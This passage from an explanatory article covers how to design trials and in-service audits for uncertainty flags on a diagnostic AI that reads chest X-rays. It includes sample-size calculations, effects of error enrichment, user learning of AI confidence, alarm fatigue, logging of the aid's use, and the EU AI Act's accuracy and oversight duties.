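|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumonia | 30 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 35 |
| Correct decisions | 92% | 92% |

If a missed pneumonia does as much harm as five false alarms, the total harm rises by 30% while accuracy stays the same.

Time per case is the last outcome to measure. Extra seconds on flagged cases suggest that users are rechecking them, and fewer seconds on unflagged cases may be an early sign that users trust the absence of a flag. Time alone can't confirm either, because people also get faster with practice.

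With this many outcomes, some may look significant by chance. If a trial tests six independent outcomes at the 5% level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 26%. The designer should name the main outcome before the trial starts and report it prominently. Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, but the main text of their paper focuses on treatment decisions and the diagnostic results, which showed similar trends, are in an appendix. For a trial of flags, a good main outcome is the share of unflagged errors that users catch, because a drop in that share is harmful and easy to overlook.

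### How many judgements the trial needs

In the running example, the flags do net harm once the catch rate on unflagged errors falls from 50% to below 44%. The trial should be large enough to detect a fall of that size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, the number of judgements of unflagged errors needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With 50% and 44%, this gives

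n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.246) / 0.0036 ≈ 1,080.

The formula treats every judgement as independent. But some people catch more errors than others, so ten judgements by one person give less information than ten by different people. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same person is ρ, the required number of judgements must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and each arm needs about 1,570 judgements from 157 people. Two arms would need 314 people, more than the 259 in Jabbour and colleagues' survey. A designer with a limited budget can keep the arms with and without flags at full size and make the other three smaller.

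Showing that flags help on flagged errors is much easier, because detecting a rise in the catch rate from one half to two thirds takes only about 133 independent judgements per arm. At the running example's proportions, a trial of that size would include about 350 unflagged errors, enough to detect the fall from 50% to 44% only about a third of the time. The trial would probably show the benefit on flagged errors but miss a loss on unflagged errors that cancels it.

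A non-significant result also doesn't prove that the flags are safe. With 1,080 independent judgements per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about four points either way. A true fall of six points is therefore unlikely if the measured fall is one point, but quite possible if it is three.

In the running example, the AI makes 87 unflagged errors per 1,000 cases. At that rate, each arm needs about 12,400 case readings to include 1,080 unflagged errors, or about 18,000 to include 1,570. With 18,000 readings, each of the 157 participants would read about 115 cases, which is two or three days' work for a doctor who reads 50 X-rays a day.

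Using several sets of X-rays is better than having everyone read the same 115, because the result from a single set would depend on ten particular errors. A suitable analysis would allow for differences between cases as well as between people, as Jabbour and colleagues' statistical model did for patients, conditions and clinicians.

### Adding extra errors

Testing a more accurate AI at its natural error rate is impractical. If only one case in 500 contained an unflagged error, each participant would have to read 5,000 cases to see ten such errors. Researchers therefore enrich the sample with more errors or withheld cases than users would normally see. Jabbour and colleagues chose half of their AI-assisted cases this way.

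Bondi and colleagues went further and used only withheld pictures. This resembles the workflow they planned, in which the AI would decide on its own for most of the 109,000 pictures that arrive in a month, and volunteers would see only the 1,000 or so that it withheld. Volunteers would therefore see one hard picture after another in real use too. A doctor who reads every X-ray would not normally see so many difficult cases in a row, and might treat them very differently from the cases in an ordinary shift.

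Enrichment can also make users more careful. If 10 of the 40 unflagged cases in a trial contain errors, the error rate among them is 25%, compared with 10.5% in the running example. Participants who notice will have good reason to check the unflagged cases. The trial would then underestimate how much users trust the aid when it doesn't flag a case, so the flags would look safer than they are. Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues varied the share of errors, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

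A designer can limit the problem by starting with a long run of cases at the natural error rate and adding the extra errors later, well spread out. A small group that sees the natural rate throughout can serve as a check. If that group catches a much smaller share of the same errors, the results from the test with added errors are too optimistic.

The results also need reweighting if the trial's mix of flagged and unflagged errors differs from the mix in service. In a hypothetical trial with equal numbers of each, flags might raise the catch rate from 50% to 67% on flagged errors and lower it from 50% to 40% on unflagged ones, for an average of 53%. With the running example's 33 flagged and 87 unflagged errors, the same rates would give an overall catch rate of 47%, which is lower than the 50% without flags.

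### What users learn with experience

Users may interpret a signal differently after they have seen how often it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how quickly this happens with an AI's confidence. Their 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI considered most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer at once. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help. After 50 rounds, people had improved with all four versions of the AI:

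| AI's confidence | Correct in first 10 rounds | Correct in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that the user gives it, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

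b is the user's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the user responds to changes in confidence. After each round, both shift in proportion to the user's surprise, which is the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) and v. At the start, b was about 0.6, so people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. With the overconfident AI, b fell to −1.9, and people took the same stated confidence to mean about a 13% chance.

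People had much more trouble with the reversed signal. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of each other group. The wording of a flag matters because someone who reads it backwards, like the physician who took an alert about unreliability for a "brilliant conclusion", may keep doing so even when feedback contradicts that reading.

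Learning what a flag means would take much longer in a clinic than in the experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time and someone who used its confidence perfectly could judge 97% of its answers correctly. In the running example, the flags separate cases with an error rate of 19% from cases with an error rate of 10.5%. By the same kind of calculation as for the trial, even a user with a perfect memory would need about 1,000 cases with known answers to notice that difference reliably. Li and Steyvers also caution that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder, and that their participants could not make independent judgements. Designers should state the measured error rates rather than rely on users to learn from experience how much a flag means.

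### What short experiments cannot show about fatigue

A short experiment can show how people respond to a new signal, but not whether they still respond after seeing it a thousand times. Li and Steyvers' experiment took about nine minutes, Wolczynski and colleagues' about 15, and Jabbour and colleagues' about 20. In the running example, a doctor who reads 50 X-rays a day would see eight or nine flags a day and about 2,000 in a working year. Participants in a short session have no backlog of patients, don't see repeated flags on the same child, and haven't had months of false flags.

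Wolczynski and colleagues found a hint that people grew weary of constant advice within 15 minutes. When the self-rated experts had first chosen a poor option, the share who switched to the recommended one fell from 57% early on to 41% later among those who always received advice. It rose from 61% to 67% among those whose aid sometimes abstained. Bad advice can't explain the fall, because all the advice was sound.

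The researchers think that constant advice was tiring to evaluate. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the estimated effect through effort was only 2.3 percentage points, compared with a 15-point difference in switching on the last two decisions. The fall from 57% to 41% was not quite statistically significant. Where one group saw abstentions, the AI recommended a different option to the other group, even if the person's first choice was already good. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the fall, but the design leaves some doubt.

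Detecting slower declines takes longer studies, like the 36-week study of clinical trial alerts that Ancker and colleagues cite. A practical way to run one is to turn on the flags one clinic at a time, in random order, over several months. Researchers can then track how the response to flags holds up in the clinics that started early, and use the clinics still waiting to see how habits change for other reasons, such as new staff or a busy winter.

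### What to log and what to adjust

Once the aid is in service, the software should record five things for every case: the detector's score, whether a flag appeared, the prediction, the user's final decision and the time spent. The clinic also needs an audit, in which a second reader examines a random sample of cases without seeing the prediction or the first reader's decision. The log and the audit together can distinguish three common problems:

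| | Alarm fatigue | Trust in silence | Change in the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Steady | Steady | Rises or falls |
| Response to flags | Weakens, even when the prediction is wrong | Steady | Steady at first |
| Time on unflagged cases | Steady | Falls | Steady at first |
| Errors missed in the audit | More on flagged cases | More on unflagged cases | Possibly more on both |
| What to adjust | Raise the threshold, stop repeated flags, separate strong flags from weak ones | Tell users how many errors carry no flag, ask for their own judgement first on some cases, plant known errors | Find out what changed, measure the AI's accuracy on the new cases, then reset the threshold or abstain |

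If users respond less to flags but the audit shows that they still correct the AI's wrong predictions, the cause is probably not fatigue. For example, a new scanner may be producing harmless image artefacts that trigger the detector, in which case the detector needs fixing.

Time spent on unflagged cases also needs to be compared with time spent on flagged ones. If users speed up equally on both, practice or a heavier workload is the likely reason. If they speed up only on unflagged cases, it is more likely that they are relying on the absence of a flag.

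The flag rate is the easiest figure to watch. In the running example, a clinic with 1,000 cases a month would expect 170 flags, and chance variation would usually leave the count between about 147 and 193. If the share of children doubled from 10% to 20%, the clinic would see about 240 flags and notice at once. A rise from 10% to 12% would produce about 184, within the normal range. Some changes will not affect the flag rate, because the detector can score new inputs as ordinary. The audit should therefore count the AI's own errors as well as the errors that users miss.

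Audits need many cases to detect small losses of attention. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% in the share of unflagged errors that users catch takes about 55 such errors before the change and 55 after, or about 525 audited unflagged cases each time. Detecting a fall from 50% to 44% takes more than 10,000 audited cases each time. Most clinics could detect the larger fall on their own but would have to pool their audits with others to detect the smaller one. Planted errors can provide extra evidence, as long as users can't tell them from real cases.

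### What EU law requires

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text) requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. *Article 14* requires the system to let the people overseeing it monitor its operation and stay aware of automation bias. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The National Law Review says these products include medical devices. Neither article prescribes flags or user trials, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.
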